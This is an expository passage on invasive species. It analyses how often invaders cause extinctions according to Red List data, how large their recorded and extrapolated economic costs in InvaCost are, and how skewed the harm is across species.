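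Another alien comb jelly, *Beroe ovata*, later arrived in the Black Sea and ate the sea walnut, which wholly or partly reversed the damage. The sea walnut's effect depended on whether it had a predator there, so an ecologist who assessed it before *Beroe* arrived would have reached a different conclusion from one who assessed it afterwards.

On the evidence in the IPBES chapter, this famous invasion doesn't count as severe ecological harm in the sense used here. The anchovy population fell steeply but the species did not disappear from the Black Sea, and EICAT grades a population decline as moderate. The branched pipe coral would get a higher grade because it has eliminated some kinds of sea fan from parts of the tropical eastern Pacific. The 0.6% therefore leaves out some invasions that most people would call disasters, while including some losses that few people outside marine biology would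 have noticed.

### Whether spread predicts severe harm

Across 67 species, Ricciardi and Cohen found a near-zero correlation between how fast a species spreads and how much damage it does. This suggests that spread is a poor guide to damage, even though it is much easier to observe. Their method should, if anything, have favoured a correlation. They graded each species by its worst recorded impact anywhere, and a species that spreads quickly reaches more places where it could do severe damage and attracts more ecologists to write about it. Finding no correlation despite this is stronger evidence than the same result from a study that compared species site by site.

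The IPBES counts show a similar pattern, though they measure establishment rather than spread. Plants make up 60% of the established species the chapter counts but caused only 15% of the local extinctions, while vertebrates make up 10% of the species and caused half of the extinctions.

The later study of grasses in northern Australia did find that spread rate helped predict serious impact. The two results are easier to reconcile if a species' total damage is roughly the area it occupies multiplied by the damage per unit area. Grasses are fairly similar to one another, so the area they cover may account for much of the difference in their total damage. Across all organisms, damage per unit area varies enormously. A snake on one small island can eliminate more native species than a weed that covers half a continent. Spread therefore matters more for the total amount of harm than for how severe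 the harm is at its worst.

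## Extinctions attributed to invasive species

Few invaders have eliminated a native species, but invaders have contributed to a large share of recorded extinctions. IPBES's *Invasive alien species affect protected areas and most natural ecosystems*, a factsheet on the 2023 assessment, reports that they contributed, alone or with other causes, to 60% of recorded global extinctions and were the only driver of 16%. Of the global extinctions in which invaders were a significant cause, 90% were on islands. IPBES rates the 60% figure as "established but incomplete", which means that experts largely agree on it although the evidence is limited.

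### The Red List data behind the 60%

The figures come from the International Union for Conservation of Nature's Red List of Threatened Species, which covered over 150,000 species when the assessment came out (IUCN 2023). Volunteer experts judge how close each species is to extinction and record what threatens it, or what drove it extinct, using a standard scheme of 12 categories. Hunting, fishing and logging fall under one category ("biological resource use") and farming under another. Category 8 covers troublesome species and diseases of any origin, and its subcategory 8.1 covers the alien ones. Assessors can give a species as many codes as they think apply.

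Smith (2020), in *The IUCN Red List and invasive alien species*, counted the codes for 33,115 species in groups that assessors had covered completely, such as mammals, birds, amphibians, sharks, reef-building corals and conifers. Leaving out partly assessed groups avoids a bias, because assessors sometimes start with species they already believe are in trouble. In the completed groups, 291 species were extinct or survived only in captivity or cultivation. Invaders were a cause for 165 of them (57%), hunting and other direct use for 135 (46%), and farming for 64 (22%). The percentages add up to more than 100 because many species had several causes. Invaders were the only recorded cause for about 47 species (16%).

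Bacher and colleagues took the 16% from Smith, but the source of their 60% is less clear. They found 327 extinct species with an invader among the recorded causes. For 186 of these, the invader was a significant cause, meaning it had caused a significant decline across most of the species' range. They describe invaders as a significant factor in "nearly 60 per cent of extinctions", without giving a denominator. Both 186 out of 327 and Smith's 165 out of 291 come to 57%, so the figure could come from either.

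The published finding fits only the figure of 165 out of 291, which means that invaders contributed to nearly 60% of all extinctions in the groups Smith covered. The figure of 186 out of 327 is only the share of invader-linked extinctions in which the invader did serious damage, so it doesn't show how common such extinctions are. Smith's count supports the published finding, but the fully assessed groups leave out most reptiles, freshwater fishes, land snails and flowering plants.

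The 60% figure also covers only past extinctions. In the same groups, invasive species affect 25.5% of the species now threatened with extinction, which ranks them fourth among threats, behind hunting and other direct use (68.5%), farming (63.5%) and building (34.9%). One possible reason is that many of the island species most vulnerable to rats and cats are already extinct.

### Why other counts give lower shares

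Counts that include every extinct species on the Red List give a much lower share. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* reports that, in the 2017 edition, alien species were among the causes of extinction for 261 of 782 animals and 39 of 153 plants, or 300 of 935 species (32%) overall. The totals include species that are only possibly extinct. Alien species were still the most common cause for both animals and plants. They came second to hunting and other direct use in a slightly earlier count limited to plants, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals.

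Most of the gap between 32% and 57% seems to come from missing information. Assessors had recorded no cause for 461 of the 935 species. Among the 474 species with a recorded cause, invaders were a cause for 63%. The true share of all 935 is 32% if invaders had no part in the other 461 extinctions, and 81% if they had a part in all of them. Dropping the 461 amounts to assuming that they resemble the rest. They may not, because biologists have studied birds and mammals far more than other animals, and invasive predators have also hit those two groups hard.

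The most recent recount, by Peh and Bird (2026) in *The Link Between Invasive Alien Species and Extinction*, has the same problem. They reviewed the records of every extinct species that the Red List linked to invaders in October 2023. Of 981 extinctions, they attributed 9% to invaders alone and 13% to invaders together with other causes. They judged invaders a likely contributor to another 10% and a possible one to 3%. They attributed the remaining 66% to factors unrelated to invaders, but that group almost certainly includes the many species with no recorded cause.

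| Extinctions counted | Number | Invaders among the causes | Invaders the only cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully assessed groups (Smith) | 291 | 57% | 16% |
| All animals and plants, 2017 | 935 | 32% | 13% |
| The same, without species that have no recorded cause | 474 | 63% | 27% |
| All animals and plants, 2023 (Peh and Bird) | 981 | 22% to 35% | 9% |

The share with invaders as the only cause is lower in the last row, perhaps partly because Peh and Bird were stricter. They accepted only the 84 species for which invaders were confidently recorded as responsible. The 2017 edition listed aliens as the only cause for 126 species.

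The figure of "60% of recorded extinctions" is fair for species whose cause of extinction is known. For all recorded extinctions, the Red List data support only a share of at least a fifth, and probably a good deal more.

### Rats, cats and a predatory snail

Most of the invaders behind these extinctions are mammals that people have carried almost everywhere. Smith found that, among the 85,604 species then on the Red List, rats had contributed to 95 extinctions, cats to 73, the rosy wolfsnail to 43, goats to 25, pigs to 22, and dogs and mongooses to 13 each. The brown tree snake had contributed to seven.

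These counts overlap because assessors often attribute an extinction to more than one invader. Scientific American's *The World's Worst Invasive Predators are Cats, Rats, Pigs and...Hedgehogs?* gives examples. Rats and cats together wiped out Japan's Bonin wood pigeon. Black rats harmed the Puerto Rican hutia, a rodent, before mongooses drove it to extinction.

A 2016 study led by Tim Doherty of Deakin University combined the Red List with about 1,000 other references and linked 30 species of invasive mammal predators to the extinction of 87 bird, 45 mammal and 10 reptile species. These 142 species make up 58% of recent extinctions in the three groups. Rodents contributed to 75 of the extinctions and cats to 63, followed by red foxes, dogs, pigs and the small Indian mongoose.

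If 142 extinctions are 58% of the total, the total is about 245, and cats contributed to about a quarter of them. Peh and Bird cite an older review that put the cats' share in the same three groups at 14% or more. The new figure is consistent with that minimum, but the gap suggests how much these estimates depend on which records a team accepts as evidence.

Invasive species mostly cause extinctions by eating native animals. *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions* (2012) linked invasive species to the loss of 82 bird species and 70 subspecies. Predation was a factor in 117 of these losses, habitat damage in 31, disease in 29 and competition in only six. *Scientists' warning* also concludes that, among invaders in general, alien predators are far more likely than alien competitors to cause extinctions.

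This helps to explain why so few extinctions are attributed to alien plants, the largest group of established species. *Alien plant invasions and native plant extinctions* found no conclusive case of a native plant that died out solely because of alien plants, and only five extinct plants on the Red List with alien plants among the causes. Plants can take a very long time to die out, so the count may be low partly because too little time has passed.

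Snail extinctions show how incomplete the lists are. People took the rosy wolfsnail from the Americas to many Pacific islands, mostly between the 1950s and the 1970s, to control the giant African land snail. It also ate the islands' native snails. Bacher and colleagues cite a re-evaluation that attributes at least 134 extinctions to it alone, about three times the number in Smith's Red List data.

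Lake Victoria may be a much bigger omission. Peh and Bird report that it lost about 300 native cichlid species after people introduced the Nile perch, a large predator, although nutrient pollution and overfishing added to the losses. Smith's data link the perch to 79 threatened species but to no more than five extinct ones, presumably because assessors have been slow to declare the cichlids extinct. If they declared all 300 extinct and named the perch as a cause, the number of extinctions attributed at least partly to invaders would nearly double.

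### Invaders, hunting and habitat loss

Rats and cats usually reached islands with people who also hunted and cleared land. *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions* found that many bird species died out within about a century of colonisation by technologically advanced people. The timing alone doesn't show which of these changes caused the extinctions.

Gurevitch and Padilla made this objection in 2004. According to Peh and Bird's account of the debate, Gurevitch and Padilla pointed out that most endangered species face several threats at once, many of which make one another worse, and linked only 2% of extinctions to invaders. Clavero and García-Berthou rechecked the causes for each species in the same data in 2005 and found a much higher share. Their work refuted the 2% figure, but the objection still applies, because other threats may have contributed even to extinctions where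 everyone agrees that an invader was present.

Suppose that farmers clear most of an island's forest, which cuts a bird population from 10,000 to 200, and that rats then eat the eggs of the last 200 until none are left. The clearing accounts for 98% of the decline, but the bird might have survived either the clearing or the rats alone. An assessor would record both causes, and the extinction would count in full towards both the invaders' share and farming's. The 60% therefore measures how often invaders had a part in an extinction, not how many species would still exist if people had never moved the invaders.

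Bacher and colleagues accept that most species lost to invaders had also suffered from hunting, harvesting or farming. They cite a review of 95 studies which found that the combined impact of an invader and other pressures was typically no worse than the invader's alone. But 74 of those studies took place in laboratories or small artificial ecosystems, so the review is weak evidence about extinctions on real islands.

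Extinctions for which invasive species are the only recorded cause are better evidence. For example, the black rat is the only recorded cause of the extinction of two species of rice rat that lived in protected parts of the Galápagos. Such cases suggest that invaders caused at least 16% of extinctions in Smith's groups and 9% in Peh and Bird's count. Even these minimums are slightly uncertain, because other causes may have gone unnoticed. Biologists have followed very few species from the arrival of an invader to extinction, and there is little clear information about extinctions before the 1950s.

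In the 2017 Red List, alien species were a cause of 300 of the 935 extinctions, while native species were a cause of only 28 and never the only cause. Some native species also multiply when people disturb a habitat, so if disturbance did the real damage and invaders merely profited from it, we would expect native species to be a frequent cause too. Assessors may suspect alien species more readily than native ones, but that bias would have to be enormous to produce a tenfold difference.

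The most direct way to test whether an invasive species is suppressing native ones is to remove it and leave everything else unchanged. *Globally important islands where eradicating invasive mammals will benefit highly threatened vertebrates* reports more than 1,200 attempts to eradicate invasive mammals from islands, with an average success rate of 85% and clear evidence that native species recovered afterwards. Eradication doesn't restore lost forest or reverse the effects of past hunting, so a recovery is good evidence that the rats or cats were holding the native population down, at least for species that survived until an eradication was attempted.

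The benefit of removing invasive mammals depends on the island. *Past and estimated future impact of invasive alien mammals* modelled which island populations of threatened and extinct vertebrates had disappeared. The losses depended on which invasive mammals were present, the island's size and rainfall, whether people lived there, and whether the native animals could fly. The model implies that controlling the right invaders could prevent between 41% and 75% of future losses. On small, dry islands, this could halve the risk to highly threatened birds and mammals, but on large, wet ones it might achieve little. These results give both sides of the dispute some support, because invaders have a large effect in the model but that effect depends on other conditions.

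### The dispute over Australia's mammals

Australia has lost at least 40 mammal species since European colonisation began in 1788, and most ecologists blame cats and red foxes for the majority. *Review of evidence that foxes and cats cause extinctions* (Wallach and Lundgren, 2025) concluded that there was no compelling evidence that either predator was a primary cause.

One study that Wallach and Lundgren criticize is a meta-analysis by Salo and colleagues, which found that introduced predators affect their prey more than native predators do. They argue that four Australian studies of poison baiting produced this result, and that those studies had no data on the predators themselves. If nobody measured how many foxes the poison killed, a rise in prey numbers is hard to attribute to the loss of foxes.

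Several analyses have found that extinctions were concentrated among mammals of the size that cats and foxes hunt, and in the dry interior, where these predators can be more common. Some other studies reject the link with body size. But Wallach and Lundgren call the pattern, if it is real, the most compelling evidence against their own view, and they know of no other explanation for it.

*Investigating the Causes of an Extinction Catastrophe* (2026), a reply to their review, rejects its premises, data and conclusions. It argues that several lines of evidence strongly implicate cats and foxes in most of the extinctions, and that controlling the two predators has had widely recognised benefits.

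The reply is probably right about the main question. Farming or drought could easily have wiped out mammals, but there is no obvious reason why either would mainly affect those of the sizes a fox can carry off. Some species also survive only on islands that foxes and cats never reached. But Wallach and Lundgren have a point about individual cases, where the evidence can be little more than that a fox was around when a wallaby disappeared.

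Even if the sceptics were right about all 40 Australian species, much of the global total would remain. If all 40 were among the 142 species in Doherty's study, removing them would leave 102, or about 42% of recent bird, mammal and reptile extinctions.

### Two shares that are easy to confuse

Invaders were among the causes of extinction for 60% of extinct native species. This doesn't mean that an invader is likely to cause an extinction. To find that chance, we have to count alien species and check how many have caused one.

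Smith's data give the first share:

$$P(\text{an invader was a cause} \mid \text{a native species went extinct}) = \frac{165}{291} \approx 57\%$$

For the second, Bacher and colleagues found that at least 44 invasive species were behind the 186 extinctions in which invaders were a significant cause. Their chapter counts 32,146 established species, so

$$P(\text{has caused an extinction} \mid \text{an alien species established}) \approx \frac{44}{32{,}146} \approx 0.14\%$$

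This is about one species in 730, and the first share is about 400 times as large. Of the 3,515 invasive species (those with some documented impact), 1.3%, or one in 80, have caused a global extinction.

The count of 44 is a minimum, partly because assessors often can't tell which species was responsible. For 49 of the 95 extinctions that involved rats, they recorded only "rat". Smith found 63 named species with any part in an extinction, which would raise the share of established species to 0.2%. Even if the true number of species were ten times higher, 98% of established species would never have contributed to a global extinction.

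Both shares can be right because a few invasive species each caused many extinctions. The 44 species caused more than four each on average, and rodents and cats contributed to over a third of the 186 extinctions. Tens of thousands of other established species caused none.

Either share can also change while the other stays the same. If another 32,146 harmless plant species had become established, the share of established species that cause an extinction would halve to 0.07%, but invasive species would still have contributed to 57% of extinctions. If hunters had instead wiped out another 291 species, with no contribution from invasive species, the 57% would fall to 28% while the first share stayed at 0.14%.

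Bacher and colleagues found that 90% of the 186 extinctions with invaders as a significant cause, or about 167, took place on islands. This figure is also easy to misread. *New global invasive species report*, a post on the forum of the nature-recording site iNaturalist, says instead that invaders are mainly to blame for 90% of extinctions on islands.

To find the share of island extinctions that invaders contributed to, which is what the post was after, we also need the share of all extinctions that happened on islands. *Globally important islands* puts this at 75% for birds, mammals, amphibians and reptiles since 1500. Of every 100 extinctions, then, 75 were on islands. If invaders contributed to 60 of the 100, and 90% of those 60 were on islands, they contributed to 54 island extinctions and 6 continental ones. That is 72% of island extinctions (54 of 75) and 24% of continental extinctions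 (6 of 25). These figures are rough because the percentages come from different groups of species, but 72% is a better answer than 90%.

Carbon Brief made a different mistake by applying the 90% figure to the more than 1,200 local extinctions that invasive species have caused worldwide. The figure refers to global extinctions, in which a species disappears everywhere.

Islands make up about 5% of the world's land but have a far larger share of extinctions from all causes. Their native species tend to have small ranges and small populations, and many evolved with few predators. A bird species that evolved without rats or cats may have no defence against them, and it can't retreat beyond the shore. Bacher and colleagues found no global extinctions caused by marine invaders. This may be because marine species less often face such fixed boundaries, although extinctions at sea are also harder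 to detect.

The 0.14% is therefore an average over very different situations. A rat that has just reached an island of ground-nesting birds must be far more likely than that to cause an extinction, and a garden plant on a continent is probably less likely.

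## Economic costs and the InvaCost database

InvaCost, the public database of published invasion costs, has cost records for only about 2.6% of established species, but the recorded costs since 1960 total more than a trillion US dollars. *InvaCost, a public database of the economic costs of biological invasions worldwide* (Diagne, Leroy et al., 2020) describes the first version, which had 2,419 cost estimates for 343 species. By January 2022 the database had grown to 13,553 estimates for 954 species.

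Many of the figures people cited before then were little better than guesses. *Recent advances in availability and synthesis of the economic costs of biological invasions* (Ahmed, Haubrock and colleagues, 2023), a review by the InvaCost team, describes the faults in the most popular ones, which came from David Pimentel and colleagues. Pimentel's team put the damage from feral pigs at $200 per pig per year, which assumes that every pig raids crops. They put the cost of rats, which eat grain, at $19 billion and the cost of cats, which eat birds, at $17 billion, without subtracting the benefit of cats eating rats.

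### How InvaCost records a cost

Each record in InvaCost is one cost estimate from one document, such as what a government spent on clearing a weed over ten years. The compilers searched academic databases and government, university and charity websites, and asked specialists for reports they had missed. Two reviewers checked each document. Estimates had to concern only invasive species. The species did not need to have harmed nature, so InvaCost includes crop pests that IPBES leaves out.

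InvaCost's compilers left out studies that reported only benefits, and *Global economic costs of herpetofauna invasions* confirms that the database has no figures for benefits. Its totals are therefore gross costs, which don't subtract benefits such as the value of Sitka spruce timber.

Some records cover one year and others cover decades, so researchers spread each cost evenly over the years it covers. A cost of $20 million from 1991 to 2000 becomes $2 million a year. If a document gives no dates, the compilers assume the cost lasted a single year, which avoids overstating it.

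They then convert every cost to 2017 US dollars:

$$\text{cost in 2017 dollars} = \frac{\text{cost in local currency}}{\text{exchange rate}} \times \frac{\text{US price index in 2017}}{\text{US price index in the year of the estimate}}$$

Suppose a weed cost farmers 80 million units of their local currency in 2000, when one US dollar was worth two units. The cost was $40 million at the time, and if US prices rose by 40% between 2000 and 2017, it is recorded as $56 million in 2017 dollars. Market exchange rates make weeding in a poor country look cheap, so Diagne and colleagues also offer a conversion based on what money buys in each country, though they lacked the data to do this for about one record in eight.

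Each record also states whether the cost is observed or potential. An observed cost is one that people have borne in a place the species has invaded. A potential cost is one predicted for a later date or for a place the species has not yet reached. If a beetle destroyed $5 million of timber in one province and foresters expect it to destroy $50 million once it reaches the next, the first figure is observed and the second is potential.

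The compilers also rate each estimate's reliability. An estimate counts as highly reliable if it comes from a peer-reviewed article, an official report, or another source that fully explains its method. In the first version of InvaCost, 1,769 of the 2,419 estimates (73%) qualified. The rating reflects whether anyone has reviewed the method or could retrace it. Diagne and colleagues make clear that a highly reliable estimate isn't necessarily realistic.

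InvaCost separates damage costs, such as lost crops and repairs, from management costs, the money people spend on keeping invasive species out, controlling them or studying them.

### Recorded totals since 1960

Cuthbert, Diagne and colleagues (2022), in *Biological invasion costs reveal insufficient proactive management worldwide*, added up the costs for 1960 to 2020, first with all records and then with a filter. The filter kept only observed, highly reliable costs and dropped records that had no clear dates or mixed damage with management. The totals are in billions of 2017 dollars:

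| | All records | Filtered records |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | 5,118.6 | 1,130.6 |
| Management | 307.9 | 95.3 |
| Total | 5,426.5 | 1,225.9 |

The filter excludes almost four-fifths of the reported damage. Some of the excluded damage is probably real, because a report can be right without explaining its method, but the unfiltered total also includes losses that may never happen. The filtered total of $1.2 trillion is the better estimate of what researchers have documented so far.

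Even the filtered total is lumpy. Damage in 2004 alone came to $216.6 billion, which is 19% of the damage for all 61 years.

The totals also leave out damage that management prevented. Cuthbert and colleagues describe a colony of red imported fire ants near Auckland airport that New Zealand dealt with for about NZ$1.4 million. If the ants had established, they would have done at least NZ$318 million of damage a year. A species can therefore have a low recorded cost because somebody stopped it early. This is uncommon, at least in the spending records, where only $2.8 billion of the filtered management spending went on keeping species out, compared with $72.7 billion on species that had already arrived.

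### The IPBES figure of $423 billion

In the IPBES assessment, Roy and colleagues estimate that the annual cost of invasive species was more than $423 billion in 2019, much higher than these totals suggest. They also report that costs have at least quadrupled every decade since 1970.

The IPBES estimate of $423 billion for 2019 must be based on a wider set of records, a trend extrapolated to 2019, or both. It is too large to be the sum of the reliable costs observed that year, because annual damage in the filtered records peaked at $216.6 billion in 2004 and annual management spending never exceeded $7.4 billion.

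The $423 billion estimate for 2019 appears to depend heavily on the trend in costs. If costs quadrupled each decade to reach that level, they averaged about $61 billion a year in the 2000s and $245 billion a year in the 2010s. The filtered records show average damage of $78 billion a year in the 2000s, which is fairly close, but they show less damage in the 2010s than in the 2000s, which doesn't fit the trend at all.

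Ahmed and colleagues attribute the recent fall to publication delays, since a loss from 2018 may not appear in print for years. InvaCost researchers often drop or reweight the latest years for this reason. This is sensible, but it makes an estimate for 2019 depend heavily on the assumption that costs kept growing as fast as before.

The growth rate is also uncertain. Some of the rise must come from ecologists and economists publishing more cost studies, although Ahmed and colleagues cite an analysis that found costs have risen faster than the research reporting them. The figures correct for inflation but not for economic growth, and a richer country has more for an invader to damage. Management spending has grown more slowly, about a hundredfold since the 1960s, or roughly two and a half times per decade. Total costs can't keep quadrupling every decade for long, because by 2059 the annual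 cost would reach $108 trillion, about the size of the world economy today.

### The share of established species with a recorded cost

The 954 species in InvaCost are 2.6% of the 37,000 established species, or 3.0% of the smaller total of 32,146 in the IPBES chapter on impacts. Of the 954, 162 have reliable, observed costs for a whole country, which is 0.4% of the 37,000. These fractions are approximate because a few species in the database have since been eradicated from the places where they were costly, and others have only potential costs.

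The share of established species with recorded costs depends on how thoroughly people have looked for those costs. The 343 species in the first version of InvaCost, published in September 2020, were 0.9% of established species. The share nearly tripled in the next sixteen months, mainly because the compilers read more documents, including some in 21 languages other than English. Large parts of Africa and Asia are still poorly covered.

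Even in the United Kingdom, which has some of the best records of alien species, most invasive species have no cost in InvaCost. Cuthbert, Bartlett and colleagues (2021) combined several lists in *Economic costs of biological invasions in the United Kingdom* and counted 520 invasive species there. Only 42 of them (8%) had their own cost estimate in InvaCost. Including species that appear only in joint estimates raises the number to 56 (11%).

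The 8% is a share of the 520 listed species, not of all established species. Most of the lists include a species only if it harms or threatens nature or people, so nearly all of the 520 were already known or suspected to be harmful. Even so, more than nine in ten had no recorded cost.

Many of the species without a recorded cost have well-known impacts, and people spend money managing them, so a missing record doesn't mean that a species costs nothing. The UK study also found that species with a recorded cost had significantly more scientific publications than those without, and that among species with a cost, the more studied ones had higher costs. Some of this correlation must exist because expensive pests attract research, but an invader that nobody has studied has little chance of getting into the database.

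A missing record can therefore mean that a species does no damage, that nobody has worked out the cost, or that the cost is included in a budget for many species. The first explanation probably covers most of the 36,000 established species without a record, because most have no documented harm of any kind. It is much less plausible for the 3,515 invasive species in the IPBES count. If all of those have caused some economic cost, then at least 9.5% of established species have done so.

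Like the list of species, the cost figures are incomplete. The filtered UK costs average £122 million a year from 1976 to 2019, but a 2010 report that Cuthbert and colleagues cite put the cost for England, Scotland and Wales at about £1.7 billion a year, nearly fourteen times as much. The lower figure averages over decades with few published costs and leaves out many extrapolations, while the higher one is meant to cover all costs in a single year. Four species account for 90% of the filtered costs that researchers could assign to a single species.

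InvaCost also captures little of the harm to nature. Of the $6.9 billion in filtered UK costs, $4.9 billion fell on agriculture and only $7.8 million, about 0.1%, on the environment. When a native beetle disappears from a wood, there is no bill to record. Economists can ask people what they would pay to prevent such a loss, but Ahmed and colleagues accept that any price for an extinct species is an imperfect proxy and question whether it is right to set one.

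### Costly species in each family

If every established species had the same chance of becoming costly, a family with 200 established species would have about ten times as many costly ones as a family with 20. Ecologists have tested this by comparing InvaCost with global lists of established species. In 96% of families, the number of costly species was about what equal chances would produce. Mammals, insects, fungi and roundworms had more costly species than expected, and a few groups such as termites, mosquitoes and cats had exceptionally high costs.

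The 96% is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a small family is unlikely to fail the test even if its species are riskier than average. If a family has 10 established species, each with a 2.6% chance of having a recorded cost, there is about a 77% chance that none of them has one. If each species' chance were three times as high, there would still be about a 45% chance of finding none. The result supports the general expectation that the number of costly species rises with the number of established species, but it doesn't show that all families are equally risky.

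### Estimating the missing costs

Most recorded costs come from Europe and North America, although many of the same species also live elsewhere. *Using species ranges and macroeconomic data to fill the gap in costs* (Soto, Courtois and colleagues, 2025) estimates what 162 species cost in countries where they are present but have no published cost. Its method extends one from an earlier study, *Unveiling the hidden economic toll of biological invasions in the European Union*.

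They began with the 162 species that had reliable, observed costs for at least one whole country. For each species, they used climate, terrain and roads to map how much of each country would suit it. They then predicted the missing costs from how recorded costs varied with that area and with a country's economic output, population and farmland. They also allowed for time since introduction, because damage seems to peak after about 46 years.

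The final estimates combine two statistical models. One of them scales up or down from countries with known costs:

$$\hat{C}_{s,i} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} C_{s,k} \prod_{m}\left(\frac{V_{m,i}}{V_{m,k}}\right)^{\gamma_m}$$

Here $\hat{C}_{s,i}$ is the predicted cost of species $s$ in country $i$, and $C_{s,k}$ is its recorded cost in country $k$, one of $n$ countries with a record. Each $V_m$ is a feature of a country, such as its economic output, and the exponent $\gamma_m$ sets how strongly costs depend on that feature. Suppose a moth cost $10 million in one country, a second country has four times the economic output, and the exponent is 0.5. If nothing else differs, the predicted cost in the second country is $10 million × 4^0.5, or $20 million.

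Recorded costs for these 162 species totaled $127 billion from 1960 to 2022. With the gaps filled, the estimate rises to $784 billion, 518% more. In Asia, estimated damage rises from $5 billion to $151 billion.

These are corrected figures. When the study came out in May 2025, the publisher's press release said that costs might be more than 1,600% higher than previously thought. Scimex reproduced the release in *The cost of some invasive species could be 16 times higher than*, and Science Media Centre Spain (2025) repeated the figure. That percentage implies a total of about $2.2 trillion, nearly three times the corrected total. The journal published an *Author Correction* (2025) in October, but the old percentage still circulates, and a few phrases in the corrected article don't match its result.

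The first draft gave another figure, a rise of 475% from a lower starting point, according to the journal's *Peer Review File*. One reviewer objected that the model had not been properly validated and that the draft presented its estimates as extremely precise. Another pointed out that a species rarely occupies all the land that suits it, so the method could overstate costs.

The second objection may matter less than it seems, because doubling the suitable area in the first draft raised the predicted cost by only about 10%. The lack of validation is more serious, though the published version reports tests on data left out of the model. It also gives a range for the total, from $228 billion to $5,025 billion, a 22-fold difference. The better of the two models explains about half of the variation in damage costs, and neither explains much more than a quarter of the variation in management costs.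 For some small countries, the estimates exceed annual economic output, which Soto and colleagues partly attribute to the limits of their method.

We can be fairly confident that costs are missing, because the same species are unlikely to cost a lot in France and nothing in India, but we are far less certain how much is missing. The $784 billion estimate also covers only some invasive species. It is smaller than the $1.2 trillion in the filtered records because those records cover many more species.

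The preprint *Global extrapolation drastically increases estimated economic costs of biological invasions* uses a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate costs for 1,419 species in 184 countries. The estimated total for 1970 to 2020 is $10.3 trillion, mostly from plants.

| Estimate | Period | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
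| Recorded costs, filtered | 1960–2020 | $1.2 trillion | $20 billion |
| Recorded costs, unfiltered | 1960–2020 | $5.4 trillion | $89 billion |
| 162 species, recorded costs only | 1960–2022 | $0.13 trillion | $2 billion |
| 162 species, gaps filled | 1960–2022 | $0.78 trillion | $12 billion |
| 1,419 species, extrapolated | 1970–2020 | $10.3 trillion | $202 billion |
| IPBES | 2019 only | – | more than $423 billion |

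Most of the gap between the two extrapolated totals comes from the difference in the number of species. Soto and colleagues' estimate works out at $4.8 billion per species and the preprint's at $7.3 billion.

That makes the choice of extra species important. At least 465 of the 1,419 have no entry among the 954 species in InvaCost, so their costs have to be inferred from other species. This inference has some support, because species in the same genus in InvaCost tend to affect similar parts of the economy, with an average overlap of 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.37 for species in general. But two related weeds can both affect farming while one costs a thousand times more than the other. Economists have had more reason to study expensive species, so a model based on recorded species may well overestimate the costs of the rest.

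### Rounded and inflated records

All of these estimates depend on the original records being roughly right. Ahmed and colleagues traced one figure that scientists had repeatedly cited, a cost of $40 billion a year for the Formosan termite, an Asian insect that eats wooden buildings. The figure goes back to an unsupported estimate of $60 million for Hawaii in 1985. One researcher extrapolated that to $1.5 billion for the United States and then to $22 billion for the world, and a later review raised it to $40 billion without giving a reason.

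The $40 billion figure appeared in peer-reviewed journals, which is normally enough for InvaCost to rate an estimate as highly reliable. The compilers also try to trace a cited cost to its original source, and discard it if that source contains no cost data. But this check wouldn't exclude an original estimate that was a guess.

Philip Hulme and colleagues looked for signs of such problems across the whole database in *Widespread imprecision in estimates of the economic costs of invasive alien species* (2024). They used Benford's law, which auditors use to check accounts. In many collections of numbers that range from small to very large, the first digit is $d$ with probability

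$$P(d) = \log_{10}\left(1 + \frac{1}{d}\right)$$

so about 30% of the numbers start with 1 and fewer than 5% start with 9. People who round or invent numbers tend to disturb this pattern.

The costs in InvaCost departed considerably from Benford's law. Rounding up seemed to be widespread, and 901 different values accounted for half of the 13,553 estimates. The most common value in any currency was exactly 1,000,000. Hulme and colleagues concluded that individual records were often imprecise and possibly inflated, though they don't doubt that the overall cost is high. Global macroeconomic data depart from the law by about as much, so the invasion cost data may be no worse than other large economic datasets.

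Rounding alone can't have distorted the total much. If every filtered cost were 10% too high, the true total would be $1.1 trillion instead of $1.2 trillion, a small error compared with the fourfold difference between the filtered and unfiltered totals.

More worryingly, when Hulme and colleagues looked into odd entries, they found that government reports without peer review often gave too little detail on how their figures were produced. InvaCost automatically rates official reports as highly reliable, so these figures pass the filter. Danish Ahmed, who worked on the analysis and led the InvaCost review, suggests using Benford's law to find dubious sources and exclude them if necessary, according to *Study highlights need for increased transparency, precision in estimation of costs associated* (2023), a summary from Gulf University for Science and Technology. The InvaCost team has also brought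 in economists to examine the method behind every entry for the next version.

The economists' review is likely to improve the total more than the digit test will. The digit test, which relies on Benford's law, counts a $1,000 weeding bill the same as a $10 billion crop loss, but the total depends mostly on the largest records. An error in one of those could change the total more than rounding in thousands of small bills.

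## How unevenly harm is spread across species

*Are the “100 of the world's worst” invasive species also the costliest?* (Cuthbert, Diagne and colleagues, 2021) found reliable, observed costs in InvaCost for 523 individual species, totaling $312 billion. Twenty of those species accounted for at least 81% of the total. The distribution looks heavy-tailed, but unevenness alone doesn't establish that. Whether it is heavy-tailed affects how far we can trust an average.

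### Skew and heavy tails

In a right-skewed distribution, most values are small and a few are much larger. A heavy-tailed distribution is an extreme case, in which the chance of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the value rises.

The number of places each alien species has reached is skewed but not heavy-tailed. *On the statistical machinery of alien species* (2014) counted 873 species alien to two of its study sites, 43 alien to eight, and none alien to more than 13. The number of species falls exponentially, by about 40% for each extra site.

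If costs also followed an exponential distribution, with an average of $1 million per species, 37% of the species that cost more than $1 million would cost more than $2 million. But only about one in 22,000 of those that cost more than $10 million would cost more than $20 million, so very large costs would be practically impossible.

The Pareto distribution, a kind of power law, doesn't fall away like this. If the minimum cost is $x_m$, the chance that a species costs more than $x$ is

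$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{x_m}{x}\right)^a$$

With an exponent $a$ of 1.2, 44% of the species above any given cost also exceed twice that cost, whether the first cost is $1 million or $10 billion. A smaller exponent makes the tail heavier.

In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the cost follows a bell curve:

$$P(X > x) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\ln x - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable is below $z$, the median cost is $e^\mu$, and $\sigma$ sets how widely costs vary. The tail is lighter than a Pareto's but heavier than an exponential's.

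The worst fraction $p$ of species account for this share of the total:

$$\text{Pareto (for } a > 1\text{): } p^{\,1 - 1/a} \qquad\qquad \text{lognormal: } \Phi(\sigma - z_p)$$

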